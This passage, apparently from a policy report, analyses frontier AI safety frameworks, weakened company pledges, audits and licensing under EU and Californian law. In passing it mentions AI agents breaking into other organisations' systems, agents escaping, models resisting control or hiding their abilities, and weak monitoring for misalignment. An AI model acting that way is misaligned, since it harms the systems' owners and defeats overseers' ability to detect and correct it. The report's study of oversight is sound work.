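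Measures against loss of control also scored badly, with a median of 6%. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Nine of the 12 had no process for finding kinds of danger they had not already listed, and the other three barely mentioned one. OpenAI had included such a process in an early version of its framework and later dropped it.

Ten companies described how they would decide whether to develop or release a model. But executives usually made the final decision, and few frameworks gave anyone else the power to challenge them. Only Anthropic described in any detail a dedicated executive in charge of these risks, and seven companies did not mention internal audits. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The EU's Code of Practice goes further by limiting how long a company can delay publication by some independent evaluators.

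The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, and nobody yet knows how to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. However, a company that matched the best commitment among its peers on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Much of this gap is in governance, where companies could adopt risk committees and auditors like those used in banking.

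The ranking is less reliable than the list of gaps. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. Smaller developers may also find it easy to promise measures they don't expect to need soon. And the ratings cover what companies wrote, which can differ from what they do. xAI promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

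### How companies rewrote their frameworks

The Seoul commitments allowed companies to change their approach if they publicly explained why. Two companies revised their frameworks during Stelling and colleagues' study, and both made some promises weaker or vaguer without a clear justification.

xAI's draft of February 2025 committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. The final version, published that August, said only that xAI "may" give qualified outsiders more information. The draft had also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 came out in July and exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber skills, and the final version left those thresholds out. The timing looks bad, though it does not prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4.

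Google DeepMind published a new version of its framework in September 2025 that was vaguer than the old one but covered more dangers, including manipulation and models that resist control. The old version gave a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 rate of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration, while the new one referred only to "historical rates". The new version also replaced the names of three committees responsible for safety decisions with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

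Several frameworks also let a company relax its safeguards if a rival is less careful. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 policy that if a competitor released a dangerous model without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI has a similar clause, and Google DeepMind's new framework lets it consider how much its model adds to the risk from competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

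There is a reasonable argument for these clauses. If anyone can already use one unprotected model to plan an attack, a careful company that holds back a second one may prevent little harm and lose its customers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include all four companies, has warned that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage.

But the clauses allow one careless company to lower the standard for everybody. Suppose three companies each promise that no more than 1% of attempts to get dangerous biological advice from their models will succeed. The first releases a model that gives such advice in 10% of attempts. The second then raises its limit to 8%, because its model is still safer than the first company's, and the third can cite both to justify raising its own. Each company also decides for itself whether the extra risk is small. In the race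 model from the first section, the leader takes less care when a rival is close behind, and these clauses make that behaviour part of company policy.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic had made the best-known promise to stop. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. If the safeguards were not ready in time, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer.

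Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protection, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The EU's duties and California's law already applied to Anthropic's main American rivals by then, so Anthropic does not seem to have expected those laws to hold them back.

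The new version relies more on disclosure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a roadmap of planned safety work, regular reports on the risks from its models, and outside reviews of those reports. An appendix covers commitments that depend on what competitors do. The company had published four further versions of the policy by 8 July.

Anthropic's promise was meant for exactly the situation in which stopping was expensive and rivals were close. Still, the company's argument has some force, because a pause by one company might only change who builds a dangerous model first. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic can still choose to stop, and it did pause the release of new advanced models that November, but outsiders no longer have a written rule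 for when to expect it to stop.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or cancelled pledges to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

### How do outsiders grade the companies?

The institute publishes its index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence collected up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. The overall grade is the average of six subject grades. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

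The reviewers found serious gaps even at the leading companies. No company had run trials to measure how much the models in the index would help people do harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that external testing of the model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". That delay looks worse since the summer's break-ins, which began inside companies' own tests.

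These grades depend heavily on judgement. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute campaigns for strict action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers who publish their models, because customers decide which safety controls to add. This is a fair point about safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul.

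METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic drew on evidence the public could not see. Anthropic had reported that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's wishes. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that the company's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

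That makes Anthropic's conclusion less reassuring about future models, since capabilities are growing quickly. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. These suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

### What have insiders said?

Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who said safety work there was hard to protect from competition, resigned in September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but considered current models low-risk. Coxon later pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi's *AI #195*, so money is an unlikely motive for his warning.

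Digital Market Reports reported that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. The same month, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, and Zvi judged in *AI #190* that it had not given a good explanation.

Robinson's criticism is especially important because the public relies on those safety reports to judge whether OpenAI keeps its promises. But people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of a company's staff, and outsiders can't easily test a general claim about culture. A record of a specific test that managers skipped would be much stronger evidence. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may produce such records, and the whistleblower protections in SB 53 make it safer for some employees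 to report them.

### What changed once the laws applied?

The clearest change is in what companies report to regulators. The AI Office now receives full safety frameworks and model reports from companies that signed the Code, and California receives summaries of the risks from internal use of models. Before these rules, a company could choose how much to publish and could stop at any time.

Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, weeks before California's SB 53 came into force. Stelling and colleagues scored the company's older, voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. If California can enforce only the compliance framework, a company could keep its more detailed promises in a document with no legal force.

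The Future of Life Institute also found that five leading developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as EU and US deadlines approached. But some of the frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. xAI and Google DeepMind weakened parts of their public frameworks in August and September 2025, just after the EU's duties began to apply. The Code does not require companies to publish the full text, so they may have given the AI Office stricter versions.

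California's law may have had more effect on how companies explain such changes, because it requires large developers to publish their reasons. xAI and Google DeepMind gave little explanation in 2025, before the law took effect, whereas Anthropic explained its revision at length in February 2026. This is only weak evidence of the law's effect, because the comparison is between different companies, and Anthropic had been publishing its policy and a list of revisions since 2023.

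The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) came out on 17 July 2025, about two weeks before the EU's duties began. The table gives a rough comparison between its scores and those from July 2026 for the seven companies in both editions, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
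| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |

Six of the seven companies improved, but only slightly. The EU's Code does not seem to explain the pattern, since Meta refused to sign it and improved as much as any other company, while xAI signed the safety chapter and got much worse. The institute added indicators between the two editions. xAI did not answer the latest survey, which may have lowered its score.

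No company appears to have said that it delayed a frontier model to comply with the EU's or California's safety rules. The best-known delay of 2026 was OpenAI's limited first release of GPT-5.6, which the US government requested, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). OpenAI had also held back full access to GPT-5.3-Codex in February under its own safety framework. California's SB 53 had made that framework enforceable, but OpenAI might have done the same without the law.

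A lack of evidence of delays is weak evidence that the laws had no effect, because a company can plan months ahead for the tests in the Code. Its release would then come later than it otherwise might have, but nobody outside the company would see a missed date.

### Why is it hard to tell what the laws have done?

To measure a law's effect, researchers would ideally compare companies that must obey it with similar companies that don't have to. They can make almost no such comparison in frontier AI, because the leading developers sell the same models in Europe and California. The Chinese companies in the index are a poor comparison group because they face Chinese rules at home, and the EU's duties apply to any model they sell in Europe.

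With so few companies, a single one can also change the result. The two Chinese developers' scores rose by an average of 0.18 points, as did those of the four American developers other than xAI. Including xAI lowers the American average rise to 0.03 points, so this lower figure may not mean that the Western laws achieved nothing.

The laws also built on existing company practices. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for the rules in the EU, California and New York. A company that meets a legal duty in 2026 may therefore be continuing a practice it began in 2023. Other companies may have prepared before a law took effect, in which case comparing the months just before and after would miss part of the change. The Seoul deadline in February 2025 also makes the laws' effect harder to isolate, because it gave companies a separate reason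 to publish frameworks that year.

Meanwhile the models have become much more capable. With or without a law, a company may add safeguards because its new model can break into computer networks. The number of incidents may also rise even if companies take more care, because an agent that escapes can now do more. In 2026, companies were also responding to the White House's intervention in June, the summer's break-ins and, in Anthropic's case, the sale of its shares.

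When Bengio and colleagues published their review in February 2026, most risk management was still voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law. It was too early to judge the results, because SB 53 had been in effect for about a month and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August. In 2025, Wang and colleagues had found little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory rules work better. Most of the evidence produced since then is in reports that companies send privately to the AI Office or the state of California.

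## Do the laws leave too much to the companies?

A company releasing a frontier model usually chooses and runs the tests, decides how much risk is acceptable and writes the report. Regulators in the EU, California and New York can question that report, but the company doesn't need their approval to release the model. Critics argue that companies still govern themselves under these laws, though with more paperwork and the threat of a fine.

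The criticism can apply even if nobody lies. Suppose a company makes four judgement calls about a model: which dangers to look for, which tests to use, how hard to push the model and how to read a borderline result. If pressure to release leads its staff to understate the risk by a third each time, a real risk of 1% will look like 0.2%. Each call might be defensible on its own, so a regulator who reviewed them one by one might find nothing to punish.

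Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the discretion in the EU's rules "invites divergent interpretations and complicates enforcement". They add that most members of the European committee that writes technical standards for high-risk AI systems come from industry, so companies also help define what compliance means. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, once said he would rather let the companies define "reasonable boundaries". Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* replied that "the chase for profits is likely to outstrip the implementation of meaningful guardrails". Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, made a similar point about the White House Accord, blaming a race that drives developers to unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people", according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'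 AI development* (2026).

Schmidt's proposal and the Accord are voluntary. The EU and state laws are stronger, because regulators can fine a company that skips a required step or lies about it. But the criticism still applies to the decisions the company makes in carrying out those steps.

### The theory behind the design

This arrangement predates AI regulation. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, compare it with two more familiar kinds of rule. A technology rule specifies the equipment or method a firm must use, such as a particular filter on a chimney. A performance rule sets a result, such as a maximum level of pollution, and lets the firm decide how to achieve it. Management-based regulation requires the firm to study the dangers it creates, write a plan for controlling them and, usually, follow the plan.

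Technology rules work best when firms are similar and their methods change slowly, because the same instruction then suits every firm. Performance rules need a result that officials can measure cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer think management-based regulation is most useful where neither condition holds. Food safety is one of their examples. Inspectors can't see bacteria, laboratory results may arrive after the meat has left the plant, and no two juice makers use the same process. In the 1990s, American regulators therefore began requiring many food companies to identify the points in production where they could stop contamination, set a limit for each point and keep records.

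Frontier AI fits this description in two ways. Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe by inspecting a finished model, and the technology changes within months. But management-based regulation also appeals to governments because they can't study thousands of different sites, such as the more than 25,000 covered by the American rule on chemical safety. Only a few companies build frontier models, and they use broadly similar methods, so a regulator could get to know each of them well.

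The approach can become a "paper exercise" if a firm is better off not finding problems. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm first decides whether to plan properly and then whether to carry out the plan. At each stage it compares the cost of acting with the penalty it expects for doing nothing.

In the first section's example, running $200 million of tests would leave the company $100 million worse off. Suppose a thorough search for dangers costs $10 million and would show that the tests are necessary. If the regulator punishes only broken plans, a company that searches will lose $110 million: $10 million on the search and $100 million on the tests it then commits to. It can avoid both losses by not searching. The company will search and run the tests only if the expected penalty exceeds $110 million for writing a careless plan and $100 million for ignoring a good one. California's SB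 53 is open to this problem because it punishes a company for breaking its safety framework but sets no minimum standard for the safeguards in it.

Coglianese and Lazer looked at three American programmes. The results are encouraging, but none of the comparisons controls for other causes.

| Programme | Result | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans for meat and poultry plants | Salmonella fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product | Reviewers found significant violations in 44 of 47 plants they examined in depth |
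| Plans to prevent chemical accidents | The industry's damage claims fell 40% between 1987 and 1997 | The first of the rules dates from 1992, halfway through the period |
| Plans to reduce toxic chemicals in Massachusetts | Toxic emissions fell 87% | Many nearby states without such a programme also did better than average |

The meat plants are the most useful warning for AI regulation. Government inspectors were always present, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. In 42 of the 44 plants with violations, the company had not fully analysed the hazards. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need another five years to review all the plans.

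Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies deserve more attention, but are unlikely to produce results "significant or reliable enough" to make them the mainstay of environmental protection. This concession carries some weight because Coglianese is one of the leading defenders of this kind of regulation.

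### How the Boeing 737 MAX passed

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, and it certified the Boeing 737 MAX. But the FAA doesn't check every part of a new design itself. It authorises some of Boeing's employees to approve work on its behalf while Boeing continues to pay them.

The *Final Committee Report* by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. Boeing tried hard to cut costs and stay on schedule. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two.

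In 2016 a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns inside the company, according to Business Jet Traveler. The committee's findings include a concern that MCAS could activate repeatedly. The employee did not pass the concerns on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough to address them. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to keep control. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, another false reading brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had already done so.

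Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The committee replied that if a "compliant airplane" could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system needed repair. The Department of Transportation's inspector general agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's system did not give the employees who acted for the FAA enough independence. According to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021), the inspector general also found that the FAA was still struggling with limited engineering resources in 2021.

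An AI company also has a close competitor, an overstretched regulator and staff who must judge their employer's product. In some ways it has more freedom than Boeing had, because AI companies largely write their own standards, while Boeing's employees applied federal ones. Boeing also had a stronger commercial reason to protect the people on its planes than an AI company has to protect strangers, because airlines stop buying planes that crash.

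The comparison with the Boeing 737 MAX fails in some ways. An independent engineer with all the documents could have seen the danger of relying on one sensor. Even the developer of a frontier model may not know what it can do, so an independent judge might miss the danger too. After a failure, regulators could ground every MAX within days, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

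The MAX is good evidence that delegation can break down under commercial pressure, but a single case is weak evidence of how often it does. The OIG noted that the FAA has historically had an excellent safety record, and the FAA built that record while relying on delegated approvals.

### Do the arguments for flexibility hold up?

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) defend management-based regulation for AI. They argue that developers know their own systems far better than any official does, and that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for regulators to prescribe the right design in advance. A ban on using race as a variable, for example, might not prevent discrimination, because a model can pick up the same pattern from postcodes. The ban could even stop developers from checking whether their model discriminates.

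A company's technical knowledge is a good reason to let it design and run tests, but the same knowledge also helps it conceal bad results. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the hazards only an expert firm can find are often the ones it can most easily hide. Technical knowledge also gives a company no special authority over how much danger other people should accept. Its engineers may be the best people to estimate that a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but whether the public should run that risk is a political question.

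A second defence is that the science is too immature for official limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes among its unsolved problems how to define acceptable risk in a way that reflects actual harm. A government that set a limit now might set it badly. But companies haven't solved the problem either, and they decide what risk is acceptable every time they release a model. Most of the current laws let a model go on sale unless somebody objects, so uncertainty about its risks favours release.

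Regulators could also set standards for the things they can measure. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, added limits on Salmonella and E. coli to its rules on food safety plans. An AI regulator could set a maximum success rate for attempts to get around a model's safeguards, or a minimum level of protection against theft. Companies could then no longer choose these limits to suit their release dates, though meeting them would not prove that a model was safe.

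Fixed rules can also become obsolete. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* makes this point about laws that prescribe every technical safeguard, and it would also apply to a list of benchmarks. But a limit on the acceptable chance of mass deaths would stay relevant much longer than the tests used to estimate that chance. Lawmakers could also let an agency update the technical details, as New York has partly done. That would keep the rules flexible without leaving the decision to the company, although an agency could still fall behind.

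The most practical defence of leaving so much to the companies is that a published promise gives the state something to enforce. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed that this works poorly if the promise is ambiguous, and a company may also be able to rewrite its promise before the state can enforce it. A law could still give the state something to enforce by requiring every company to make certain promises.

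Coglianese and Crum want regulators to keep checking on companies. They write that human oversight is essential, and that a poor record may justify more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results or official approval of a firm's safety plan. Several frontier developers acquired such a record in 2026, when their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Even the theory's defenders therefore give grounds for stricter rules than most frontier developers now face.

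### Who should pay and choose the auditor?

An auditor who depends on a company for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient, and Coglianese and Lazer expect private auditors to be at least slightly more lax than government inspectors. The regulator then has to watch both the company and its auditor.

Financial auditing has had the same problem. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Andersen had been earning more from consulting and other work for Enron than from auditing it. In 2002 Congress barred audit firms from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit. It also created a public board to inspect audit firms and gave independent directors the job of hiring the auditor, though the company still pays the auditor's fees.

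The White House Accord copies part of this system. National Law Review reports that an independent committee of each company's directors should oversee the auditors' reports. The companies have set January dates for board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). But a financial audit mainly protects investors, whom directors already represent, while a safety audit mainly protects the public. Independent directors may stop managers from misleading shareholders and still agree with both groups that an early release is worth the risk. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also consider wider interests, but outsiders can't easily enforce that duty.

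A regulator could instead collect a fee from every frontier developer and use it to pay auditors, so that no auditor depended on one client. If the regulator also assigned the auditors, companies could not choose lenient ones.

A government that assigned auditors could also choose badly, by excluding experienced groups for their politics. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials distrusted many of the best-qualified evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally want to slow AI development. Choosing auditors at random from a licensed pool would limit favouritism by both companies and governments, but it requires more qualified evaluators than now exist.

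Somebody must also decide who qualifies as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, a question the Accord leaves open. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance, so it could gain from a rule requiring accreditation. The question is still fair, because a firm with long experience checking computer security may know little about how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

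An auditor's access matters as much as its independence, as METR's reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI showed. To be thorough, an auditor would need the model without its safeguards, the original test records, interviews with staff and the right to publish a critical conclusion.

Even then, an AI auditor lacks the kind of detailed official standard that a financial auditor checks against. Audits would therefore be much more useful if a public body set at least some of the limits.

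### Could a government test the models itself?

Government testers don't need to please a client. They may also know things that private evaluators don't, such as secret information about biological weapons or foreign hacking methods. If they choose the tests, the company can't pick easy ones.

Such testing requires expert staff. The American meat inspectors were present every day but still couldn't judge a safety plan. Officials placed inside AI companies would likewise achieve little if they could only check that the company had filled in the right documents. The FAA had skilled engineers, but they struggled to both certify planes and oversee the Boeing employees who did certification work on the agency's behalf.

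Government testing centres are probably easier to fund than to staff. The proposed $100 million annual budget for CAISI, the US centre, is less than Anthropic takes in on an average day. But AI companies want to hire the same people as the centres do, and can pay them more. Britain's AI Security Institute has still built a respected testing team with public money, which suggests that the hiring problem can be solved.

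Secrecy is a harder problem. Officials have good reason not to publish a test that shows how a model could help someone make a pathogen. But if all the results are secret, nobody outside can tell whether the officials tested thoroughly or ignored a warning. A testing body could publish which dangers it tested for, how long it had access to the model and whether the company made changes, without the dangerous details.

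Governments also have their own interests. Officials may want a powerful model for their armed forces or intelligence agencies, or may not want to embarrass a national champion. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests that Britain might do best to keep its institute as a separate source of expertise for an independent regulator. Its scientists could then report a danger without having to decide whether to block a company's product.

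### Would licensing work better?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes moving towards licensing in stages. At first, companies would notify the government before a frontier training run. Later they might have to assess the risks before training starts, and eventually some runs might need a regulator's approval, as rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments already do. Approval before training could also cover models that a company never intends to sell, such as the OpenAI prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack.

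Coglianese and Lazer's analysis partly supports licensing. They think it helps for regulators to get involved early when nobody can say in advance exactly what a good plan looks like, or when firms have a reason to hide information. The main obstacle to advance approval is usually the number of sites. Canada approves fish processors' safety plans in advance, while the US regulator, which has fewer resources, checks them afterwards. There are only a few frontier developers, so advance approval should be much more practical for them.

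Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the size of the danger. Suppose a month-long review would halve a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so it would be worthwhile if the delay cost the company and its customers less than that. If the original chance were only 0.1%, the review would have to cost less than $50 million. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth for a particular model, so people can do the sums correctly and still disagree about licensing.

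Regulators can be too cautious or too lenient. The public would blame an official who approved a model that caused a disaster, but might never notice a useful model that stayed off the market, so officials are likely to be too cautious. Commercial and political pressure can have the opposite effect, as it did with the MAX. The value of a licence depends on the judgement behind it, and the FAA had left much of that judgement to Boeing's employees.

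Licensing also gives politicians a power they could abuse. A government could hold up a model because its maker had criticised the president, or approve a rival's model because its owner was a donor. Secret criteria, like those of June 2026, would make such favouritism hard to detect.

Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would make abuse harder. A deadline would also help, but the law would have to specify what happens if the regulator missed it. Automatic approval would return the decision to the company whenever the regulator was short of staff, while automatic refusal would let officials block a model by doing nothing. A compromise would be limited release to vetted users until the regulator decided.

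### What would stricter rules cost?

Opponents of stricter rules have no good estimate of what frontier safety rules would cost. The trade group CCIA's $600 billion figure covers state AI laws of every kind, very few of which concern catastrophic risk.

The direct cost of testing looks small for a leading company. Anthropic takes in $200 million, the amount in the first section's example, in little more than a day. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* argues that companies already assess risks when they plan a training run, so sharing the assessment with the government would not be "a significant additional burden". That is plausible for paperwork, but the argument leaves out delay, which could easily cost a leading company more than the tests.

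Any fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require audits of companies with as little as $50 million in revenue, but a company that small would be covered only if it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. If an annual audit cost $5 million, it would take 10% of that company's revenue but add only about 1.5% to its average annual development spending, so it would be unlikely to decide whether the company survives. Exempting small firms would be risky, because a company can build a dangerous model before it has many customers. Public money for their audits would protect competition better than an exemption.

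The argument about China is harder to answer. President Trump and his allies fear that strict rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. China's filing system also delays launches, but not research.

How much of its lead a country would lose depends on the kind of rule. If American companies were six months ahead and had to wait a month for a review before each release, their products would reach the market five months ahead. They would not lose another month with every model, because research could continue during the review. Reviews that delayed training, or limits on how fast a model's abilities could grow, could reduce the lead repeatedly. Later releases might also slow research by reducing revenue, but that effect is probably smaller.

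Some safety rules would help a country keep its lead. *From Turing to Tomorrow* proposes a duty to protect models from theft, and a rival that can't steal a model has to build its own. It also argues that rules based on what many companies already do could set a high bar "without driving innovation offshore". A company would gain little by moving abroad if the rules covered every model sold in the country, wherever its developer was based. But no country can make a foreign company slow down its research, so stricter national rules would not remove the pressure from foreign competition.
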